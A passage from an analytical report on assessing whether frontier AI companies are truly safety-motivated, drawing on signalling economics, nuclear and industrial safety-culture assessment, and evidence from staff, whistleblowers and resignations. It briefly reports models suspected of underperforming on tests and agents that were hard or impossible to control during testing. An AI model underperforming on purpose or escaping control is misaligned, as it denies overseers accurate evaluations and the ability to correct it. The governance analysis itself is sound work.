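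The pulp mills support this reply. They sold a commodity in a highly competitive market, and competition did stop any of them from getting far ahead. The average True Believer still discharged about a quarter as much BOD as the average Reluctant Complier, even though two of the True Believers had struggled financially throughout the 1990s. Anthropic is another counterexample, since it refused the Pentagon's terms and went on competing at the frontier.

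If a company argues that the world is safer with it in the lead, it can defend almost any profitable decision as a safety measure. The argument may be sincere, but it does not count in the company's favor under this procedure, because a merely compliant company would make the same decisions.

### What signalling costs

A costly signal mainly costs the company revenue, but it can also harm the public. Customers who cannot get Aldmoor's model may use Brayfield's. Suppose two million people do so throughout the three-week delay, and serious misuse affects ten per million users each week with Brayfield's model, compared with four per million with Aldmoor's. The delay then causes 36 extra cases. If there is a 10% chance that the engineer's suspicion is right, waiting reduces expected harm only if the hidden flaw would have caused more than 360 cases.

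The Information reported that Google has signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon amid opposition from its employees. If the military can get what it wants from another supplier, a company's refusal may reveal a good deal about the company without changing what the military does.

Spending that makes nothing safer can show that a company wants a good reputation, but not that it cares about safety. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $30 million to each of two companies, Aldmoor and Brayfield, and a further round of testing costs $40 million. Aldmoor values the harm prevented by the tests at $25 million, and Brayfield values it at nothing. Aldmoor comes out $15 million ahead and runs the tests, while Brayfield would lose $10 million and does not. If the same $40 million went on a conference and a glossy report that prevented no harm, both companies would lose $10 million, so neither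 would spend it. If the conference and report cost only $20 million, both would pay for them.

Companies will spend money on precautions that are just for show as long as their audience cannot tell them from real ones, and this work takes time from people who could be testing models. Assessors can reduce this waste by giving credit only for precautions that would be worth having even if nobody were watching.

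Thomas proposes that Congress make every frontier AI company join an industry body that writes binding safety rules under government supervision, much as American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. No company would then lose customers to a less careful rival by following the rules. The scheme would probably make the public safer, but a company that held back a dangerous model would no longer stand out. Assessors would have to look inside the company for evidence of its motives.

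## Measuring safety culture: the methods and their record in other industries

Nuclear regulators took up the idea of safety culture after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that good written procedures were not enough. Assessors have since examined culture at oil refineries, aircraft makers and banks. Assessors in these industries have had decades to learn when the methods work and when they fail, so their record is relevant to anyone who wants to assess the culture of an AI company.

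### How an assessment works

A nuclear operator can ask for an Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA). According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, at least two specialists typically spend two to three weeks on the assessment, and a follow-up visit comes 18 to 24 months later. The specialists use five methods, which an IAEA self-assessment guide describes in detail. Suppose a similar team visits Brayfield, the merely compliant AI company that filed its odd test score and released its model.

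The team sends everyone an anonymous questionnaire to compare departments and ranks. At Brayfield, 85% of staff agree that anyone can delay a release over a safety concern. Such a figure can look more precise than it is. The IAEA warns that a response rate below 70% weakens the results, and that questionnaires may detect symptoms but miss their causes.

Interviews are better for finding causes. Assessors ask open questions, such as how the company makes decisions about safety, and let people talk about what matters to them. Brayfield's engineers say they could delay a release, but none can name anyone who has. Some people hold back because interviews are not anonymous. Others use the interview to air old grievances.

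In focus groups, the assessors watch colleagues talk to one another. Brayfield's engineers discuss the odd score freely until a product manager joins them, then drop the subject. Their silence is evidence of who has power, though a pollster would regard it as lost data.

The assessors also observe ordinary work. At one release meeting, managers spend four minutes on test results and forty on the launch date. A single meeting is weak evidence, because people behave differently when someone is watching and observers tend to notice what relates to their own specialty.

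Documents take the longest to review, and the team can start on them before it arrives. A policy may describe how a company intends to behave, or only how it wants regulators to think it behaves. Brayfield's policy lets any evaluator request a repeat test, but the log contains no requests in two years.

The assessors analyse the results of each method separately before combining them, so that an early impression from one does not influence how they interpret the others. They also describe the culture before they judge it. For example, they can record that nobody has requested a repeat test in two years, but they do not say that the company should encourage such requests until they have compared their findings with the IAEA's standard. At Brayfield, the questionnaire and the written policy suggest that staff are allowed to stop a release, but the interviews, the focus group, the meeting and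 the empty log suggest that nobody expects them to.

Such an assessment is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. Suppose six assessors spend three weeks at a company where 1,000 people each take half an hour over the questionnaire, 100 give one-hour interviews, and eight groups of eight meet for 90 minutes. This takes 18 working weeks of the assessors' time and about 17 of the staff's. At $10,000 a week, the total is roughly $350,000, compared with the $150 million that Aldmoor's three-week delay might cost. Brayfield could easily afford an assessment, so commissioning one is weak evidence of a company's motives, and the findings are more informative.

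### Practices, values and assumptions

Assessors go to this trouble because the most important parts of a culture are hard to see. The psychologist Edgar Schein described organisational culture as the basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and teaches to newcomers because they worked well enough. He distinguished these assumptions from an organisation's visible practices and its members' stated values.

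Aldmoor and Brayfield might both hold a safety review before each release (a practice) and tell new employees that safety comes first (a stated value). But if people at Brayfield assume that a worrying test result is nearly always a false alarm, their review is a formality. They may never have put this assumption into words, and asking them directly would not reveal it. The assessors have to infer it from what people do when they get a worrying result.

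Practices are also easier to fake than assumptions. A company can set up a review board in a month, but the IAEA cautions that new policies and procedures rarely change a culture whose underlying values stay the same. Assessors can also misread assumptions, particularly when they already have a theory about the company, which is one reason to use several methods.

Safety climate is what staff say in a survey about how their workplace treats safety at that time. It can drop after layoffs and recover after a pay rise while the underlying assumptions stay the same. Researchers often say a single survey measures "safety culture", but it measures climate. Surveys are much easier to repeat across many sites than interviews and observation, so most of the statistical evidence is about climate.

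### How the US nuclear regulator uses culture findings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the companies it licenses to have a good safety culture, but it does not legally require one. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC cannot enforce this statement because it is not a regulation. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners told staff to only communicate and educate unless they received further instructions. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the NRC for declaring safety culture important without taking any steps to require it.

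NRC inspectors do consider culture, as an explanation of other failures. If an inspector finds that a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the plant has to correct that whatever the reason. The inspector can also record the main contributing cause, such as poor control of work. According to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), at the time of the study four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months counted as a theme, and the NRC opened a formal issue if it thought the plant was doing too little about it.

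When a plant's performance has seriously declined, the NRC can send its own culture assessors. Its April 2025 procedure requires them to examine each trait of a good safety culture with at least two methods, and at least two people must collect the information independently. The NRC picks focus group members at random, so managers cannot choose them. The assessors ask for a year of minutes from senior management meetings, a sample of performance reviews and the basis for managers' bonuses, and they reconstruct how the plant handled particular events. They disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture.

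Under this approach, the legal case rests on specific failures, so no court has to decide whether a company's culture is good enough. But the regulator learns about culture mainly after things have gone wrong. The approach also depends on inspectors recording small failures in some detail, and they will soon record less. The NRC has decided to sort findings by broad area only, and changes it adopted in March 2026 will leave fewer findings of very low significance on record. Together with cuts from 2025 and others it had proposed for security inspections, these changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC points to 25 years of real improvement in performance, but repeated minor findings are what used to prompt a closer look at a plant's culture.

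### Whether scores predict safety

Morrow and colleagues ran the best available test of whether survey scores correlate with safe operation. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of all such sites, to rate 110 statements on a seven-point scale. One statement was that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals. They received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site, and kept the 60 statements that worked best. Then they compared each site's average score with its safety record for 2010 and for 2011.

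The table shows some of the correlations. A negative number means that sites with better scores had fewer problems, and "n.s." marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Findings linked to poor handling of known problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
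| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

In the full set, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, but the relationship is probably real, though modest. If a correlation is 0.3, a site in the better half on the survey has about a 60% chance of being in the better half on safety, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a good score distinguished safety-motivated AI companies from merely compliant ones equally well, which is a generous assumption, it would raise the estimated probability that a company is safety-motivated from 30% to 39%.

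The direction of causation is uncertain, because staff at a site that had an emergency shutdown in spring 2010 may have rated the site lower that summer as a result. The 2011 figures partly reduce this concern, but Morrow and colleagues did not check whether the survey predicted 2011 any better than the site's 2010 record would have. Their 48% response rate was also well below the IAEA's 70%.

Statements about the respondent's own sense of responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with safety. Statements about whether people at the plant promptly identify and report dangerous conditions were much more closely related to it, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations to the NRC in the two years. Nearly everyone believes they personally take safety seriously, so survey questions at an AI company should be about what colleagues and managers do.

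Other industries show links of similar strength. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies:

- Clarke (2006) found an average correlation between climate and accidents of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and of 0.35 in six that followed people forward (both in the direction of better climate and fewer accidents).
- Christian and colleagues (2009) found −0.39 between an organisation's climate and safety outcomes in six studies.
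- Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 between climate and injury rates in 11 studies.

A weakness of much of this research is that the same people often rate the safety climate and report on safety behaviour. A worker who is angry with his boss may report a bad climate and plenty of corner-cutting, and one who wants to please may report neither. Consistent with this, climate in the meta-analyses correlates at 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' reports of their own safety behaviour, but at only 0.22 to 0.39 with accidents and injuries. Part of that gap may be real, since accidents also depend on luck. The nuclear study largely avoids the problem because most of its safety measures came from inspectors and plant records.

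Accidents can also change what people say about safety climate. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Clarke's result suggests the opposite, because the link between climate and accidents was stronger in studies that measured climate first, but only six studies did this. A five-year study by Neal and Griffin suggests that climate affects accidents more indirectly. Climate affected people's motivation and then their behaviour, and behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate by itself did not.

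### When good ratings hid danger

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

The plant had been getting the best marks in the NRC's rating system. There had been warnings, such as filters clogged with rust particles and a photograph from two years earlier that showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. But the ratings mostly reflected events such as shutdowns and equipment failures, and the slowly corroding lid had caused none. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the NRC's good opinion of the operator had also led it to inspect less and ask fewer questions. The good rating had made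 the danger harder to find, and any scheme that inspects trusted companies less runs the same risk.

After the discovery, investigators readily found a weak safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) attributes severe safety problems at Davis-Besse to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them. *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, a guide from the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, reports that independent evaluators described decision-making there as "very top-down" in 2003. Evaluators who know that a plant nearly failed tend to interpret ambiguous evidence harshly, so these findings do not show that an assessment in 2001 would have identified the weak culture. The NRC revised its inspections in 2006 to pay more attention to safety culture.

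BP's Texas City refinery recorded the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although three workers died there that year. In March 2005 an explosion at the site killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves while its pressure valves deteriorate. The nuclear study fits this pattern, since workplace accidents were the only safety measure with no significant link to the overall culture score in either year.

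An AI company could make a similar mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives offensive answers. That number could fall every quarter while the company was losing its ability to control its agents.

A culture survey detected the danger at Texas City, which the injury rate had not. The refinery's manager had hired consultants, who surveyed more than 1,000 workers and reported in January 2005 that fear of a catastrophe was exceptionally strong. The explosion came two months later. Assessors should ask to see a company's past surveys and find out what managers did about the worst answers, because a failure to act on a frank survey is better evidence of the company's priorities than the survey itself.

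Boeing had the visible parts of a safety culture, but many of its employees did not understand them. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new flight-control system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

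The expert panel reported in February 2024, a month after a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. It had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, and it found that procedures kept changing, which confused employees. Boeing had reorganised the unit whose engineers check designs on the regulator's behalf, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against those engineers through pay and layoff rankings. A reviewer who had read only Boeing's safety policies would have missed most of this.

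These three cases are famous because the warnings failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a good rating is correct. But they show that an assessor needs to know exactly what a rating measures before relying on it.

### Psychologists in the boardroom

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank decided it had paid too little attention to how bank directors make decisions. It hired organisational psychologists, who have worked alongside its ordinary supervisors since 2011. They read board papers, send questionnaires, interview directors and sit in on board meetings, where they note who speaks, who stays silent and whether anybody challenges the chief executive. They discuss the patterns with the board and ask it to deal with the risky ones. The central bank explained the approach in a 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*.

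In one respect, this method suits AI companies better than a survey of the whole workforce. A handful of people usually decide whether to release a model, and their habits affect that decision more than the average opinion of several thousand employees does. Watching Brayfield's managers discuss the odd score would have been more informative than a large number of questionnaires.

Directors can behave well while a supervisor is observing a meeting, but the supervisor can compare that meeting with minutes from before anyone expected a visit and with what junior staff remember. It is harder to know whether the Dutch approach has made banks safer, because the central bank keeps its findings about individual banks confidential, and bank failures are too rare and have too many causes for a simple comparison.

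### What carries over to AI companies

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to prove that the risks are acceptably low, and it lists safety culture among the evidence they could offer. The interviews, observation and document review used in other industries would need little adaptation, because they assess how people make decisions rather than reactor physics.

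The statistics transfer much less well to frontier AI companies because there are so few of them. With 63 sites, Morrow and colleagues could detect correlations of about 0.25. With ten companies, a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, and none of the studies described here found one that strong between climate and accidents. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 companies. Morrow and colleagues cite a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had the same sample-size problem, with results that were in the expected direction but not significant. Researchers could get larger samples by comparing teams within companies, though team scores might miss problems that start with a company's leadership.

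There have also been few AI accidents to check the scores against. The nuclear industry has the same problem, so it uses smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, instead. An AI regulator could count how often a company loses control of an agent during testing, which OpenAI told California had happened to it more than 80 times. But a company that looks harder will find more of these events, so a high count may mean the company is careful. Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure because a plant can hardly overlook one.

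Fast growth makes an assessment go out of date. Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees doubles in size every year, and a fifth of existing staff leave each year. After two years it has 4,000 employees, and only 640 of them, or 16%, were there for the first assessment. An IAEA-style follow-up after 18 to 24 months would then cover mostly different people. Assessors would need to return every few months and compare recent arrivals with longer-serving staff to see whether newcomers are learning the old assumptions or bringing their own.

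AI agents now do part of the work at AI companies, and assessors can't study them through focus groups. But people still decide how to respond when a monitoring system flags an agent's behaviour. An assessor could check 50 such alerts from the past quarter to see how long each one went without a response, who closed it and why.

Managers will also try to influence the result. They can coach staff or schedule the survey just after bonuses. If they tie their own pay to the score, they also have a reason to ask staff for high marks. The NRC's rules on random selection and independent assessors make this harder, and a year of old meeting minutes is difficult to fake. As with any auditor, the assessors' independence also depends on who pays them.

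Even an accurate finding about a company's safety culture is better evidence of how the company will behave than of why. An unplanned shutdown costs a nuclear plant a lot of money, so even a purely selfish owner has good reason to want staff who notice problems early. An AI company may also build a good safety culture because it prevents expensive mistakes. Habits that protect only outsiders might not survive a new chief executive who wants to cut costs.

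Some safety scientists would object to measuring culture at all. The IAEA's *Culture for Safety* contrasts the view that organisations have a safety culture, as one part among others, with the view that organisations are cultures, which differ in how well they can meet safety requirements. On the second view, a company cannot simply add a safety culture, and an assessor cannot grade it separately from everything else the company does. Kroll and colleagues argue similarly that safety depends on how people, technology and incentives interact. They warn that organisations often perform risk management as an end in itself, and companies could easily come to treat a culture score the same way.

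The objection is strong against league tables. The IAEA's guide says its method does not yield a performance index, and one organisation's results are not directly comparable with another's. Morrow and colleagues write that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. The NRC replaced its earlier system of broad ratings in 2000 because people saw it as inconsistent and highly subjective, according to its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

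But an assessor doesn't need a grade. The survey correlations show that even crude scores contain some information, and a company's scores can usefully be compared with its own earlier ones. Assessors can learn more by reconstructing particular decisions, as the NRC's do. For the odd test score, they would find out who raised the suspicion, who heard about it, what the managers knew about the consequences of waiting, and what happened afterwards to the engineer who spoke up. They would find a three-week delay at Aldmoor and a form filed the same day at Brayfield.

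## What staff reveal: surveys, reporting channels, whistleblowers and resignations at AI companies

Employees, such as the engineer who suspected Aldmoor's model of underperforming, work at a company all year, while culture assessors visit for a few weeks. Employees know which objections their managers took seriously, but their careers, shares and quarrels affect what they say and when they say it.

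### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree under Measure 8.3 to "promote a healthy risk culture". The chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives seven indicators of such a culture as examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory need not show any particular one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the enforcement powers that the European Commission was due to gain in August 2026 include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them.

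Signatories to the Code must record the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and show these records to the European AI Office on request. The Code's glossary includes governance commitments, such as the one on risk culture, among mitigations. The AI Office therefore has a good argument for requesting evidence about culture, although the Code does not specifically mention survey data or personnel files. The last three columns of the table below suggest how the Office could use each indicator.

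| Indicator | What a regulator could request | What a merely compliant company would produce | What is hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Messages to staff, recordings of company meetings | A yearly video from the chief executive | What leaders wrote in the week a bad test result threatened a launch |
| Staff can discuss and challenge risk decisions | Minutes, dissenting memos | An agenda item for objections | Decisions that changed after a junior employee objected |
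| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus formulas, reporting lines | A chart with a separate risk team | Pay and promotions of people who delayed a launch |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Questions, response rates, results by team | A high average on mild questions | Several years of results from a survey that outsiders ran |
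| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on reports | A log with dates, findings and outcomes | A hotline and a short log of small matters | Expensive changes that the people who made the reports can confirm |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and dated emails | The same policy and emails | Almost nothing |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks | Personnel files, exit agreements | A written ban on retaliation | The later careers of people who reported |

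Aldmoor and Brayfield would both send the yearly email about whistleblowing because it takes almost no effort. Pay and promotion records are more informative, but they cover few relevant cases. Suppose ten people at Brayfield delayed a launch in the past three years and two of them have since been promoted, compared with 40% of similar colleagues. The gap could reflect punishment, but even if delaying a launch had no effect on promotion, two or fewer of the ten would be promoted about one time in six. An assessor would have to ask the other eight what reasons their managers gave for not promoting them.

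The wording on retaliation is also unclear. It protects a person "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities", and a company could argue that this does not cover talking to a journalist. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. The dismissals are consistent with either protecting secrets or punishing critics. A regulator could compare them with how OpenAI treated product staff who mishandled similar information.

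### Why many internal reports can be a good sign

The number of safety reports that staff file depends on how willing they are to report as well as on how many problems there are, so a company with many reports can look more troubled than one with more problems. Suppose staff at Aldmoor notice 40 safety problems a year and report 30 of them, while staff at Brayfield notice 60 and report six. Aldmoor has more reports, but only ten of its problems are unreported, compared with 54 at Brayfield.

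The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether this happens in practice in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies, gave them access to more than a million anonymised reports from employees of American public companies. They compared each company's hotline use with the lawsuits and government fines it faced later. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, they said that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less money paid in settlements over three years.

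The study is observational, so good managers may have caused both the high number of hotline reports and the low number of lawsuits. It also covers ordinary corporate problems such as harassment and accounting fraud, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for dangerous AI models. But it is a good reason not to count a large number of reports against a company. A regulator that did so would give companies a reason to discourage reporting.

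If regulators rewarded long logs instead, Brayfield could ask every team to file two reports a quarter and fill its log with trivial problems such as broken door locks. Outcomes are harder to fake, so an assessor could pick 20 reports at random, find out what changed after each, and ask the people who filed them whether they would do it again. Even an excellent channel is weak evidence of motive, though, because a company that cares only about money would also want to pay 20% less in settlements.

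### Legal protection and its gaps

Employees who fear for their jobs will report less, and several laws are meant to reduce that fear. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. Because the law requires all large developers to have a channel, having one no longer distinguishes them from each other.

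SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A product engineer who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 probably doesn't protect someone who tells a newspaper that managers rush every launch, because that complaint doesn't identify a specific danger and the law doesn't cover reports to newspapers.

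The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. If an employer later demotes someone who made a report, it must prove it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public, but generally only if official channels failed or the danger is imminent. Samwald and colleagues note that Measure 8.3 does not change these duties, so a company cannot avoid them by choosing other indicators.

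Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security flaws or dangers in AI systems even when no law forbids the conduct, which matters because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. It would also stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection.

New York City may go further and pay AI whistleblowers. Its council is considering a pilot incentive programme, according to WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI*. The package would also protect employees and some contractors, and give whistleblowers 25% of any money the city recovers because of their complaints, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. None of this is law yet. Another bill in the package would fine companies up to $25,000 each time they deploy certain models without outside validation and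 a human-controlled off switch. A whistleblower's share of one such fine would be at most $6,250, which is unlikely to persuade an engineer to risk a career at a frontier company, though it might persuade one who has already left.

A bounty also makes it harder to tell why a witness came forward, just as the threat of a fine makes it harder to tell why a company follows safety rules. This matters little if the witness provides documents, because an internal memo is equally good evidence whoever hands it over, but it matters more if the evidence is one person's opinion of the company's culture.

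Contracts have kept more AI staff from speaking out than the lack of whistleblower rewards has. From 2019 or earlier, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. The practice became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and told a Vox reporter. He was prepared to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

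In June 2024, 13 current and former AI employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Semafor, *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns*, 2024). An assessor should therefore give less weight to the silence of anyone who left OpenAI before May 2024, because many of them could not afford to speak. A company that wanted outsiders to trust the silence of its former staff could publish its exit agreements and invite everyone who had signed one to talk to the regulator. It would risk little by doing so if its former staff had nothing damaging to tell.

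### David Robinson on OpenAI

An assessor weighing an insider's account needs to know what the person could have seen, which claims others could check, and what the person gained or lost by speaking.

David Robinson scores well on the first of these. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026: "As the company sprints from one launch to the next ..."

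In part of his essay, Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving safeguards. He calls it trial and error and thinks that it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI has never hidden this approach, so outsiders learn little about its motives from hearing that it exists. A company could sincerely believe that small early failures prevent large later ones.

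Robinson's judgement about care is more informative, because few outsiders can compare what happened before 12 launches with the published reports. A regulator could also check it by asking how many days evaluators had for each of the 12 models, how many tests they had to drop, and whether those numbers got worse. If Robinson is right, evaluators should have had less time per launch or left more work unfinished.

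According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he also thought it was nearly impossible to push for basic change from inside at the speed the company was moving. This bears directly on the Code's indicator about challenging decisions, because a junior engineer is unlikely to slow a launch if the person who led the safety reports could not.

OpenAI answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told reporters that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint. Robinson's account could still be true, because a company can pause occasionally and rush the rest of the time. OpenAI could give a better reply by disclosing the dates and reasons for those pauses, in confidence to a regulator if it did not want rivals to read them.

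### Jacob Coxon and the price of leaving

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. She contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from Google after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation.

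An assessor can treat forgone equity like any other costly choice. Suppose an engineer at Aldmoor would receive shares worth $400,000 by staying another two months. An engineer who wanted only attention could wait, collect the shares and then resign just as publicly. If the engineer leaves at once, speaking early or getting away from the work is probably worth more than $400,000 to them. But if a new employer has offered $300,000 to start immediately, leaving costs only $100,000, and if managers were about to dismiss the engineer anyway, it costs nothing. Kokotajlo's refusal is harder to explain in these ways, because he stood to lose shares he had already earned and could have kept by signing a form.

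Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. But he criticised both companies in the same sentence, so his conflict of interest is less serious than if he had attacked only Anthropic.

The sacrifice is evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but not that he is right, and his belief is mostly about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would cut corners under pressure to race. His resignation should therefore barely change an assessor's estimate of how Anthropic has behaved. His statement that he had not seen such a compromise even counts slightly in the company's favour, because he had every opportunity to accuse it of something worse, although he had only four months to look.

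Some departures give an assessor even less evidence. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. His words could describe a company that betrays its values or one that constantly argues about them. An assessor could find out which only by interviewing Sharma, who might not agree to it.

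### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to question company staff and former insiders about AI. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture, and quoted Coxon's testimony that the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that they were intensely focused on safety.

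The staff's assurances are almost no evidence of motive, since a safety-motivated company and a merely compliant one would both send somebody to give them. Testimony from former employees is stronger evidence, but those who testified were not a random sample. The speaker's office had described its best-known witnesses as whistleblowers, and a former employee who thought the company was careful would have had little reason to testify at City Hall.

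The companies' choice of witness may be slightly more revealing. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose people who work on policy. A tester can answer questions about what happened in a particular test, and might say something the company would regret. But Anthropic may have thought a scientist would make a better impression.

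Hearings are more useful when members ask for facts that somebody can verify later. Any witness will say yes to "Do you take safety seriously?" If a council member asks how many times in the past year a safety team requested a delay and how many times it got one, the witness has to give a number, refuse or promise a written answer. Anyone can then compare a number in the public transcript with evidence from a later lawsuit.

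### Doubts among staff who stayed

Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some sources described tests in which a model had been difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

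Unlike people who resigned in September, employees still at a company know about its current models. Anonymity also lets them speak without losing their jobs or shares, but it means nobody outside Axios can check what they had access to.

Two dozen colleagues who have read the same internal test report and discussed it with each other are not independent witnesses. They are also a small fraction of the staff, so an assessor can't tell whether 5% or 60% of employees share their doubts, or whether the share is higher at one company than at the other. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that the danger worries people who know the models well, but they don't help much in ranking the two companies.

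One claim from staff concerns executives' motives. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that multiple employees worried that executives would put profit before safety and felt that the executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks". This is a prediction by people who know the executives, and the companies' next few releases will test it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". An assessor can see whether either company keeps its promise when a rival launches first.

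The anonymous surveys in Measure 8.3 could turn such reports into a measurement. A regulator could require every signatory to ask its staff whether they agree with the same statement, such as "If the safety team asked for a month's delay, our executives would agree". Suppose 70% agree at Aldmoor and 35% at Brayfield. Neither figure means much alone, but a gap that wide would be hard to explain by mood, especially if it were as wide between the two safety teams as between the rest of the staff.

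### Who leaves and who stays silent

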